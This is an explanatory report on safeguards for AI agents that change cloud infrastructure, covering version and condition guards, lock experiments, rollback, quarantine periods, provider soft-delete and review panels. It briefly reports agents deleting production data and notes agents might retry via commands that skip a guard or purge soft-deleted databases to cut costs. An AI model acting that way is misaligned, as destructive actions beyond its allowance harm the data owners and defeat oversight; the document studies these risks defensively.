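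DynamoDB has a similar guard. AWS's *Optimistic locking with version number* gives the example of a shop whose stock record shows 10 bananas and is at version 1. A program that sells some of them sends DynamoDB an update that applies only if the record is still at version 1. The update reduces the stock and sets the version to 2. If another sale has already changed the record, DynamoDB rejects the update, and the program reads the record again and retries. AWS advises limiting the number of retries because each one requires another read.

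Terraform refuses an outdated saved plan in much the same way. According to an answer on HashiCorp's forum, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, each snapshot of the state file has a serial number, which rises with every new snapshot, and a lineage, an identifier shared by the whole series. A saved plan records both, and Terraform applies it only if both match the latest snapshot. Checking the lineage protects against a swapped file. If Grigorev's agent had saved a clean-up plan before unpacking the old archive, Terraform would presumably have refused to apply it afterwards. But the agent ran a new destroy command after the swap, so Terraform had no earlier plan to compare.

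The serial number changes only when Terraform's own record changes. If the quarter-end job connects to billing-archive after an agent saves a plan to delete it, the serial number stays the same and Terraform still accepts the plan. The guard can also block a harmless action. In *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, a user gets the stale-plan error when trying to reread a plan while Terraform is applying it.

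A guard can also test the relevant facts instead of the version. A Kubernetes patch can include a condition on a particular field, so an agent could ask for a fifth copy of a service only if there are still four. The request would go through even if somebody had edited the service's description in the meantime.

When a decision depends on several records, the system needs a transaction, which groups several reads and writes into a single step, or a lock, which makes other programs wait until its holder has finished. AWS's *Best practices for handling concurrent updates in DynamoDB* recommends version checks when conflicts are rare and retries take little work, transactions when several items must change together, and a separate lock table for long-running work. Each lock in that table has a lease that expires unless the holder keeps renewing it, so a crashed program doesn't block the others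 forever.

Kubernetes has no transactions across several objects, so an agent can't ask it, in one request, to delete a database only if no scheduled job refers to that database.

### How ShiftGuard compares the guards

A failed version check tells an agent that something changed, but not whether the change matters. Zheng and colleagues measured how often this distinction affects the outcome, using a test system called ShiftGuard. It covers 16 infrastructure operations, including restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting someone a role. Each operation has a written list of conditions that must hold. For example, before an agent promotes a snapshot, the snapshot must have passed validation and must not have been promoted already, and policy must allow the promotion.

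The researchers paired harmful changes with harmless ones. Suppose an agent reads version 17 of the record for a snapshot that has passed validation. In the harmful case, a new validation fails and the record moves to version 18. In the harmless case, an audit update moves the record to version 18, but the snapshot is as good as before. Some harmless changes, such as a note in a separate monitoring table, don't touch the record.

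They collected 3,456 proposals by running three small models on 4 examples of each of 16 operations, under 6 conditions and with 3 random seeds. They then froze the proposals so that every guard would receive identical requests. For the main comparison, they ran the operations on a PostgreSQL database. A script proposed the action that was correct for the data it had read, and the test software forced a change between the read and the write. Each method was tested on 1,600 harmful changes and 1,600 harmless ones.

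| Method | Unsafe writes after harmful changes | Refusals after harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 0% |
| Separate check just before the write | 100% | 0% |
| Version of the whole system | 0% | 100% |
| Version of the row | 0% | 80% |
| Conditions on the row | 0% | 0% |
| Transaction in PostgreSQL's strictest mode | 0% | 0% |
| Lock on the row | 0% | 0% |
| Conditions on the row, with permission checked in another system | 20% | 0% |

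The 80% rate of needless refusals results from the test's design. A row version check refuses whenever the row has changed, and 1,280 of the 1,600 harmless changes altered the row. A company where people rarely edit the relevant records would see far fewer needless refusals.

The separate check did no better than no check because the test software always made the change between the check and the write. In another test, changes arrived at random while agents paused for up to 0.3 seconds. Up to 66% of attempts ended in an unsafe write without a check, compared with at most 0.2% with a separate check after the pause.

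These tests were also much harsher than ordinary operations. At the heaviest load, a change landed in about three-quarters of the 0.3-second gaps, which implies four or five changes a second to each resource. Rereading just before the write therefore removes nearly all the risk of an accident, and an agent should do it even if the service offers no commit guard.

At the same load, the version guard's needless refusals rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts as the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%. When 70% of changes were harmless, agents safely completed 33.5% of attempts with the version guard and 77.8% with the condition guard.

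The condition guard depends on a complete list of conditions. When the researchers removed the policy condition, every write that followed a withdrawn permission went through. They also tested five hazards that their lists didn't cover:

- Someone's approval had expired.
- Another program had already promoted a newer snapshot.
- Another program was already replacing the same credential.
- The quota for extra workers had run out.
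- A new job had started to refer to a file that the agent was about to delete.

The condition guard let all five through in every trial. The version guard stopped the first three because those changes altered the row, even though nobody had thought to write a condition for them.

For an irreversible deletion, the version guard's needless refusals seem worth accepting. If somebody corrects billing-archive's owner tag and the agent's delete request fails as a result, the company pays for a little more storage while the agent checks again. Needlessly refusing a restart during an outage could prolong it, so a condition guard is probably the better choice in that case.

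### What the model contributes to the check

A version check also needs the right version number. The researchers replayed the models' own proposals with two forms of the guard. One used the version number in the model's proposal, and the other used the number the runtime had recorded when it served the read. With the first form, 4.9% of proposals led to unsafe writes, and with the second, none did.

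Suppose the model reads version 17 but writes 18 in its proposal. If a failed validation then moves the snapshot to version 18, the numbers match and the guard lets the promotion through. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini gave a different version from the one it had seen, and 14.7% of its proposals led to unsafe writes. It accounts for nearly all of the 4.9%, because the other two models usually copied the number correctly. The field name, "expected_version", may have contributed, since a model could take it to mean the version it expects after its own change.

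The runtime already has the number and can pass it directly to the guard with almost no overhead, so there is no reason to rely on the model to copy it, even though a larger model would probably do so more reliably.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a runtime could skip the guard when the model was confident. Each proposal came with a confidence rating, and 87% of the ratings were in the top tenth of the scale. To check whether the ratings were informative, the researchers calculated the chance that a randomly chosen safe proposal had a higher rating than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random ratings would give 0.5, and the three models scored between 0.41 and 0.57.

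Two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, scored 0.53 and 0.49. A more capable model probably couldn't score much higher, because the harmful change doesn't appear in its context. The snapshot there shows "validation passed" whether the later change is a failed validation or an audit update, so the model has no basis for being less confident in the harmful case.

The model matters more after a refusal, when it decides whether to try again. The researchers took 1,839 cases in which a harmful change had led to a refusal and varied the message the agent received.

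| Content of the refusal | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The version changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A condition failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, and the value found | 1.6% |

Including the current record in the refusal message reduced unsafe retries by more than 21 percentage points, and so did stating that a condition had failed. Naming the condition reduced them by another 3.6 points. The benefit of including the current record is consistent with the Concord experiment, where an alert without the new text helped little. The guard would have kept refusing these retries, so better wording mainly prevents wasted attempts. But it might also prevent damage if an agent reacts to a refusal by looking for another way to make the change, such as a command that skips the guard.

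Retrying was unsafe in all of these cases, so an agent that gave up after every refusal would have had a perfect score. The experiment doesn't show whether clearer messages also help agents try again when they should.

The experiments used only open models small enough to run locally in compressed form, so the rates of miscopied versions and unsafe retries may be quite different for the models companies use. The comparison of guards depends less on the model, because a guard treats the same request the same way regardless of the sender. The main limits of that comparison are that it used one local PostgreSQL database with synthetic traffic and that the same team wrote both the guards and the rules for judging them.

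### A new reference during a deletion

Of the five hazards, the new reference to a file most resembles the billing-archive accident, and Zheng and colleagues tried to fix this hazard. In their database, a file's row stores a count of references, but a separate table lists the jobs that actually refer to the file. They compared three ways of deleting a file, with 100 trials for each combination.

| Deletion method | Reference added before the delete starts | Reference added while the delete is under way |
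|---|---|---|
| Condition on the file's own row | Deleted every time | Deleted every time |
| The same, plus a search of the reference table | Refused every time | Deleted every time |
| Shared lock first, then the search | Refused every time | Refused every time |

The condition on the row fails because a new entry in the reference table doesn't change the file's row. Adding a search of the reference table seems to solve the problem, and it does if the new entry is complete before the delete starts. To see why it fails when the two overlap, suppose billing-archive is the file and finance's deployment tool is adding the quarter-end job:

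1. The finance tool locks billing-archive's row and adds its reference, but has not yet committed the change, so other programs can't see it.
2. The agent's delete command starts. PostgreSQL fixes the view of the data that the command will use, and this view doesn't include the new reference. The command then waits for the lock.
3. The finance tool commits its change and releases the lock.
4. The delete command continues with the view from step 2, finds no reference and deletes billing-archive.

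The view in step 2 is a consistent snapshot, but it is out of date by the time the command uses it. In the version that works, the agent first requests only the lock and, once it has it, runs the search as a new command with a new view, which includes finance's reference. The median time for a delete rose only from 2.11 to 2.31 milliseconds.

The method works only if every service that might add a reference takes the same lock. After getting the lock, the service must check that the database still exists, or it could add a job for a database the agent has just deleted. For billing-archive, the company would have to change both schedulers, every deployment tool and the web console. An accountant's spreadsheet that connects directly to the database would still bypass the lock, as would an auditor's program in another company's account.

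A company can avoid changing every tool by making access depend on registration. If each user needs its own credential to read billing-archive, the service that issues credentials can take the lock and record the reference. This would also cover the auditor and the spreadsheet, but it wouldn't work with a shared account such as "reporting".

Kubernetes has a partial substitute called a finalizer, a marker that a program can place on an object. After a delete request, Kubernetes keeps the object until someone has removed every finalizer. Finance could put a finalizer on an object that its job needs, although anyone with permission to edit the object could remove the finalizer.

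None of these guards would have prevented the original billing-archive accident. The quarter-end job existed long before the agent looked, and nothing relevant changed between the agent's last read and the deletion. A guard repeats the agent's earlier checks, so if those checks didn't include finance's scheduler, the guard wouldn't detect the job either.

### Decisions that depend on other records

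In ShiftGuard's comparison, a fifth of the harmful changes got past the guard that left permissions to another system, because someone withdrew the permission just after the check. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem with ATR, a layer that records why an agent decided to act. In the paper's example, an agent proposes an £80 refund under a £100 limit and waits for approval. If the limit falls to £90, ATR keeps the decision. If the limit falls to £50, or another worker has already issued the refund, ATR blocks the agent's refund. If someone corrects the record to show that the product wasn't defective, ATR sends the agent back to planning. If the customer's name changes, ATR only updates the name.

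The order and the refund limit are separate records. In one test, the limit changed after ATR had approved the refund but before the payment. A guard that checked only the order's version let the payment through in all 100 runs, because the order hadn't changed. When the guard also checked the limit's version, it refused the payment in all 100. The runs repeated a single scripted case, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how often the problem happens.

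The same is true of ATR's main result, in which all 210,000 runs matched the expected outcome. Those runs repeated 15 cases with fixed rules and no language model. The researchers also wrote the conditions by hand, which is probably the hardest part in practice. When they randomly removed the only link between a crucial fact and the decision in 1%, 5% and 10% of cases, almost exactly the same percentages of unsafe actions went through. ATR therefore needs a nearly complete record of what a decision depends on, and large companies' incomplete dependency maps suggest this will be hard to get.

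ATR rechecks only the conditions that a change could affect. In these tests, it checked an average of 0.6 conditions per change, compared with 6.0 when it rechecked everything. This saved only microseconds or milliseconds. It could save more time if each condition required a slow query to a cloud service, but an agent usually has time to recheck everything before a deletion.

Two actions can also conflict without changing the same record. Suppose billing-archive has two copies and the company requires at least one. Agents A and B each see both copies, then A deletes the first and B deletes the second. Each copy is unchanged when its delete request arrives, so both version checks pass and the company loses both copies.

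*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives an example with the same structure. A team has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day, and two agents each transfer 1 credit from different accounts. Each transfer is within the limit on its own, but together they bring spending to 11. Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, protects both the accounts and the shared budget until the transfer is complete. In a test with 256 transfers and enough budget for 50, MasuGate let exactly 50 through, while the existing policy engine Cedar let about 81 through when it received the budget figure with each request.

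A single lock on everything would also have worked, but it would have made unrelated operations wait. MasuGate locked only the budget that a transfer affected, so it completed 64% more operations per second than a single lock did when each operation took 10 milliseconds.

Peng and Wu also tested three ways to handle the time while a person considers an approval. The system can check again when the answer arrives, hold the budget so that other requests wait, or reserve the amount and refuse any request that would need it. When another agent wanted the same budget, checking again prevented overspending, but every pending approval became useless because the other agent had spent the money first. Holds and reservations preserved every approval. A reservation refused the other agent at once, while a hold made it wait for the approval, which took a second in the test but might take hours in a company.

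Preserving the approval makes sense for a purchase but not for a deletion. If finance adds a job that reads billing-archive while a manager is considering whether to delete the archive, the new job should take precedence and the approval should lapse. Checking again when the manager answers achieves this. A hold would block finance's change for hours, though the delay might alert finance to the planned deletion.

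Both systems depend on the services they protect. Peng and Wu write that if a service can't enforce the necessary guarantee, a company should either not deploy MasuGate for that service or openly weaken what it promises. Lyu and colleagues recommend against taking an irreversible action if the final check can't include a record the action relies on. Applied strictly, this recommendation would stop an agent from deleting billing-archive in most companies, because no single check covers everyone who might read it.

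### Undoing changes that make things worse

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, protect a system by checking after a change instead of before it. STRATUS is a group of agents that repairs failures in cloud services. Before it acts, it records the state of the system and calculates a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × machines out of action,

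where the weights w are positive. It then carries out a plan of at most 20 commands and calculates the score again. If the score is higher than before, or the system has crashed, STRATUS undoes the whole plan.

With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in one benchmark. It solved only 3 when it retried without undoing its failed attempts, and 2 when it had a single attempt. The numbers are small, but the difference makes sense because a failed repair can make a system harder to fix. STRATUS also solved 9 of 18 problems in a second benchmark. That result is less convincing because in eight of those problems it took advantage of an artificial fault that restarting a program removed, and real faults often survive a restart.

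The method assumes that nobody else changes the system at the same time. STRATUS lets only one of its own agents write at once, but this doesn't stop an engineer or another company tool from making changes. If an engineer corrects a setting while STRATUS is trying a repair, undoing the repair could also erase the correction. Chen and colleagues list the lack of concurrency control as a limitation. A version check in the undo step would at least detect the engineer's change.

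There is little evidence from live systems for any of these methods. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research, reports that the evidence for safeguards such as rollback in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. It found only one study of such applications in production.

STRATUS blocks actions it can't reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not detect every destructive command. If the rules missed the command that deletes billing-archive, the severity score wouldn't reveal the mistake, because nothing would raise an alert or break a service agreement until the quarter-end job ran, up to 61 days later. STRATUS would therefore keep the change.

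## Removing resources in reversible steps

No amount of checking can prove that nobody needs billing-archive. A longer observation window can still miss a yearly job, a map can omit an auditor's program, and a commit guard only repeats the checks the agent already thought of. If some deletions will be wrong anyway, a company should make them easy to undo. It can switch billing-archive off and keep the data. When the quarter-end job fails, finance can call the platform team to switch the database back on.

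This waiting period, called a quarantine, costs money. According to Microsoft's *Soft delete for Azure Cosmos DB (preview)*, the company keeps charging for a deleted database as if it were active for as long as the customer can restore it. For a database that costs $10 a day, a 61-day quarantine would cost $610. In the earlier example, 21% of the databases on a 30-day rule's list were still in use. At that rate, the quarantine saves money on average if losing a live database would cost more than about $2,900. Losing years of invoices would probably cost more than that, but losing a copy of test data may not.

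Waiting also keeps data that a company may be required to erase, which is one reason Microsoft lets authorised users purge a deleted database early. Old machines are a security risk too. In Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* (2025), one of the company's network architects warns that hackers often get in through unused servers. Quarantining billing-archive reduces this risk compared with leaving it running, because a database that accepts no logins is harder to attack.

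A quarantine doesn't help with changes that do harm at once. If an agent opens a database to the whole internet, closing it an hour later doesn't undo any copying that has already happened. Switching off a busy login service locks people out within seconds, even if an engineer can easily switch it on again. Reversible removal works best for rarely used resources, where the main danger is finding out too late that the data is gone.

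### What each step reveals

To remove a resource carefully, a team announces the removal, cuts off access, waits for complaints, makes an independent backup and then deletes the resource. Engineers call the second and third steps a scream test, because they turn something off and see who screams. Microsoft used scream tests about a decade ago, before moving its servers to the cloud, because it didn't always know who owned each server. About 15% of the machines were unused, which was more than its engineers had expected.

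Hess, a system administrator writing for Red Hat, describes a similar 30-day routine. Staff notify everyone concerned and back up the whole system. They unplug it from the network for two weeks, then leave it switched off in its rack for two more before removing it. Hess has sometimes had to reverse the process so that somebody could retrieve files at the last minute.

An announcement can uncover needs that produce no traffic, such as a legal duty to keep old invoices. But the replies aren't very reliable. Microsoft's *Managing resource efficiency in Azure and on-premises datacenters* (2015) reports that owners typically said they needed their servers, and that some were just hoarding them. A lack of replies is also weak evidence that nobody needs the resource, because an accountant may depend on the quarterly report without having heard of billing-archive.

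Cutting off access reveals users that monitoring and maps have missed. The quarter-end job fails wherever it runs, even in an account that nobody has connected to the map, and its owner sees the error. If the database logs refused logins, the platform team can also check the logs for attempts instead of relying on complaints. A refusal that names the platform team would be much clearer than the "404 Not Found" returned by a deleted Cosmos DB database, which a badly written program might treat as "no invoices this quarter".

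Microsoft's 2015 procedure raised the pressure gradually, with about a week for each stage:

1. A login window asked users to contact the IT department.
2. The server restarted every four hours.
3. Staff disabled all its services.
4. Staff asked for permission to decommission it.

Staff could reverse a stage quickly by moving the server to a different group. In seven months they put 15,000 servers through the process and decommissioned 7,000, and 98% of owners responded within 30 days. The process worked well for finding owners, but the case study doesn't include the number of servers staff removed by mistake. The first two stages might not have affected a quarterly job at all. If the services stayed off for the last two weeks, the job had only a 15% chance of running during that time (14 days out of 91).

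A scream test doesn't reveal every need for a resource. Nobody connects to a standby database until the main one fails, and Microsoft exempted its disaster recovery servers from the test for roughly this reason. Copies can also hide the effect of a deletion. When someone deletes a database on Amazon's managed service, AWS turns each read replica in the same region into an independent database. If finance's job reads a replica, it keeps working, but on data that stopped changing on the day of the deletion.

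The backup step tests whether the company can recover its data, provided someone restores the backup and checks it. To be independent, the backup should also be stored where the agent's credentials can't reach it. The best time to make it is after access has ended, when nobody can add more data, although Hess's routine of backing up first protects against a machine that won't restart.

### How long the quarantine has to be

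Let T be the number of days between a job's runs, W the observation window and Q the length of the quarantine. The agent flags the database if the last run was more than W days ago. The quarantine then misses the job if the next run is more than Q days away. With x as the number of days since the last run, both happen when

W < x < T − Q.

If the agent checks at a random moment, the chance of this is (T − W − Q)/T, or zero once W + Q reaches T. For the quarter-end job and a 30-day window, T is 91 and W is 30:

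| Quarantine | Chance that the database is purged | Out of 20 quarterly databases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 13 |
| 2 days | 65% | 13 |
| 14 days | 52% | 10 |
| 30 days | 34% | 7 |
| 61 days | 0% | 0 |

A 30-day quarantine therefore saves only about half of the 13 databases that the rule wrongly flags. It saves even fewer if the agent acts as soon as the rule flags a database. The agent would then always quarantine billing-archive 30 days after its last run and purge it on day 60, a month before the next run.

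Sixty-one days is a minimum. The gap between two quarter-end runs can reach 95 days, which requires 65 days of quarantine, and finance also needs time to notice the failure and trace it to the database. Tying the end of the quarantine to the calendar may be simpler, for example two weeks after the next quarter-end close. A yearly job would need a quarantine of 335 days after a 30-day window.

The formula depends only on the sum of W and Q, so each day added to the observation window takes a day off the quarantine. Observation is less disruptive because it leaves access in place, but it can't completely replace the quarantine, since a user that monitoring misses will show up only when access ends.

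Users who need a resource at irregular times are harder to detect. If an auditor asks for old invoices at random, four times a year on average, there is a 52% chance that no request will come during 30 days of observation followed by 30 days of quarantine. Extending the quarantine to 61 days reduces this chance only to 37%. For such users, an announcement or a long-lived backup will probably help more than a longer quarantine.

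### How long providers keep deleted data

Cloud providers offer safeguards that block a deletion or delay its effects. Deletion protection makes the service reject the request until someone turns it off. Soft delete hides the resource but keeps it for a while, so it works as a short quarantine. Retained backups preserve the data after the resource is gone, but an engineer has to restore it.

Most of the default periods are too short for billing-archive. Cosmos DB keeps a soft-deleted database for one day unless the customer chooses a longer period of up to 30 days. Customers must apply for the feature and, during the preview, ask Microsoft's team to carry out a recovery. Customers have five days to restore a deleted PostgreSQL flexible server, according to *Restore a deleted server in Azure Database for PostgreSQL flexible server* in Microsoft's documentation for China.

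Google Cloud's *Cloud SQL backups overview* describes a final backup that customers can request when they delete a database. Google Cloud keeps it for 30 days by default. Its rule for idle databases is also based on the previous 30 days, so a customer who acts on the rule and accepts the default faces the 34% risk in the table. Customers can extend the retention period to a year, or to ten years with the "enhanced" option, and either would cover a quarterly job.

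On Amazon's service, a final snapshot lasts until someone deletes it, which makes it the best default among these for billing-archive. Automated backups are less useful because, even if the customer keeps them, they all expire one by one on the old schedule. AWS's *Retaining automated backups* therefore strongly suggests taking a final snapshot as well.

An agent may also be able to bypass these safeguards. Since Microsoft bills for soft-deleted databases, an agent working to reduce the bill may purge them early. Customers can set a minimum period during which Cosmos DB rejects a purge, but it can be zero. A sensible arrangement lets the agent soft-delete a database but allows only a person to purge it. Soft delete also covers only whole resources, so it wouldn't have helped the Railway customer who erased data inside a running database.

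### Backups that disappear with the resource

A backup is of little use if the request that deletes the database also deletes the backup. By default, Amazon deletes automated backups along with the database, though any copies in another region survive. Google Cloud stores standard backups in the same project as the database, so deleting the project deletes both. It stores enhanced backups in a separate project, so they survive if the database's project is deleted, and customers can lock them against early deletion.

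Azure SQL Database goes further. Microsoft says that since February 2026, customers have been unable to delete a database server while it has long-term backups that they have made immutable. An agent would have to remove those backups first, and it can't do that until they expire.

Separate storage preserved UniSuper's backups in 2024, when Google Cloud's automation deleted part of the Australian pension fund's systems. No AI agent was involved. Google Cloud traced the deletion to an operator who had left a parameter blank while setting up the affected service. The backups were in the same region, but the deletion did not cover Google's storage service, where they were kept.

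### What Railway changed after the PocketOS deletion

Railway knew before the PocketOS incident that its API lacked the dashboard's 48-hour delay on deletions. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explains this difference between the API and the dashboard to a customer who had asked for help with a lost volume. That volume was deleted on April 13, 2026, eleven days before PocketOS lost its own.

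Abdelwahab explains that within days of the PocketOS deletion, Railway gave the API the same 48-hour delay. It also began delaying backup deletion. The company plans to make it clearer how much access each token grants. It recommends that customers connect agents using short-lived tokens limited to the projects the customer selects. Railway's own agent prepares destructive changes for the user to review before they take effect.

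The two-day delay would have been enough for PocketOS, which noticed the loss by the next morning, but it would reduce the risk for billing-archive only from 67% to 65%. Railway's *Backups* lists monthly backups that last 89 days, which would be long enough in many cases if they remained after the volume was deleted. Abdelwahab doesn't say how long Railway now keeps backups after a deletion.

### Review by other agents

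Changes that do harm at once need a check beforehand, and many companies rely on review for this. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, propose a panel of AI reviewers. An agent that wants to change something submits a precise description of the change, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and a record of what it read and why it decided to act. The software then calculates a risk score between 0 and 1:

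R = 1 − (1 − R₀)(1 − ηU), where R₀ = max(B × P, γI, λD).

B is the share of the infrastructure affected, P is the level of privilege required, I is how irreversible the change is, and D is how sensitive the data is. U is the uncertainty, which rises when the evidence is old or incomplete. The Greek letters are constants that the company sets. Because the formula takes the maximum, an irreversible deletion gets a high score even if it affects only one small database.

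Depending on the score, two, four or seven reviewers examine the proposal. They run on different models and have different roles, such as security auditor or backup specialist. Each works in a sealed environment with a copy of the relevant system state, which trusted software fetches separately so they don't have to rely on the agent's observations. The software weights their votes by past reliability, and a reviewer in a critical role can veto the change. A separate gate carries out an approved change only if the system's version number is still the one the reviewers voted on.

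He and Yu tested the panel on invented proposals to change clusters, databases and access rights. They ran each of the 250 safe and 120 unsafe proposals five times.

| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent that proposed the change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

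The mixed panel approved about two unsafe changes in 600 attempts. A review typically took between 1.5 and 4 seconds, and a high-risk review cost about 8 cents. The single-model panel did no better than an agent reviewing itself, but comparing it with the mixed panel isn't quite fair, because all its members used a small, fast model while the mixed panel included stronger ones. When the reviewers had generic instructions instead of specialist roles, unsafe approvals rose to 14.8%.

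A panel adds less protection when its members make the same mistakes. He and Yu simulated this by making the reviewers' errors increasingly likely to coincide. Unsafe approvals by the mixed panel rose from 0.1% with independent errors to 8.4% with fully shared ones.

The experiment provides little evidence about stale or incomplete context, however, because He and Yu labelled each proposal on the assumption that the supplied system state was true. If that state had omitted the quarter-end job, they would have labelled deleting billing-archive as safe and counted approval as correct. They also wrote 40 ambiguous proposals with important information missing, but left these out of the safety results.

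Suppose the evidence omits a real user with probability m, and reviewers wrongly approve a share e of unsafe deletions when the evidence is complete. If they approve whenever no user appears in the evidence, the overall share of unsafe approvals is

m + (1 − m)e.

A 30-day window misses a quarterly job about 67% of the time. With m at 67% and e at 0.3%, the reviewers approve about 67% of the unsafe deletions, and reducing e to zero would barely change that. The uncertainty term U might bring in more reviewers, but seven models reading the same 30 days of connections have no more evidence than one model does.

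Reviewers need evidence that could be right when the agent's evidence is wrong. For billing-archive, that might be the list of jobs in finance's own scheduler, login records that cover a full quarter, or an answer from someone in finance. A second chart from the same monitoring system wouldn't count. Reviewers should also be able to reject a deletion because nobody has checked an obvious place, even if all the listed sources agree.

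The version check at the gate can also miss a job that finance adds in its own account while the panel is voting, because He and Yu give each part of the system its own version number.

### Review by people

He and Yu argue that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve them carelessly. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. They included human review only to compare speed, and they assumed a typical wait of 12 minutes, so their results can't show whether people would have caught more unsafe changes than the panel.

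Human approval can fail, as it did when Grigorev let the destroy command proceed. Incident reports are a poor guide to how often this happens, because bad deletions that reviewers stop rarely make the news. Reviewers do have an incentive to approve requests. If one request in 500 is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.8% of the time and finishes the queue much faster.

Who reviews a proposed removal may matter more than how carefully they read it. A second platform engineer would see the same inactive database and wiki page as the agent, while someone from finance might recognise the database's name at once. Microsoft has replaced its old scream test with a review about every six months, in which each team gets a list of its own apparently unused resources and is left to clean them up. This works only if the ownership records are right, and an owner may still not know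 who else reads the data.

Staged removal can make the reviewer's job easier, because only the final purge needs careful approval. By then, the reviewer has evidence the agent didn't have when it first flagged the database. Many engineers would have deleted billing-archive after seeing "no connections in 30 days." A much better reason would be a record showing that access was off through a whole quarter-end with no refused logins, and that finance confirmed it had no use for the data.
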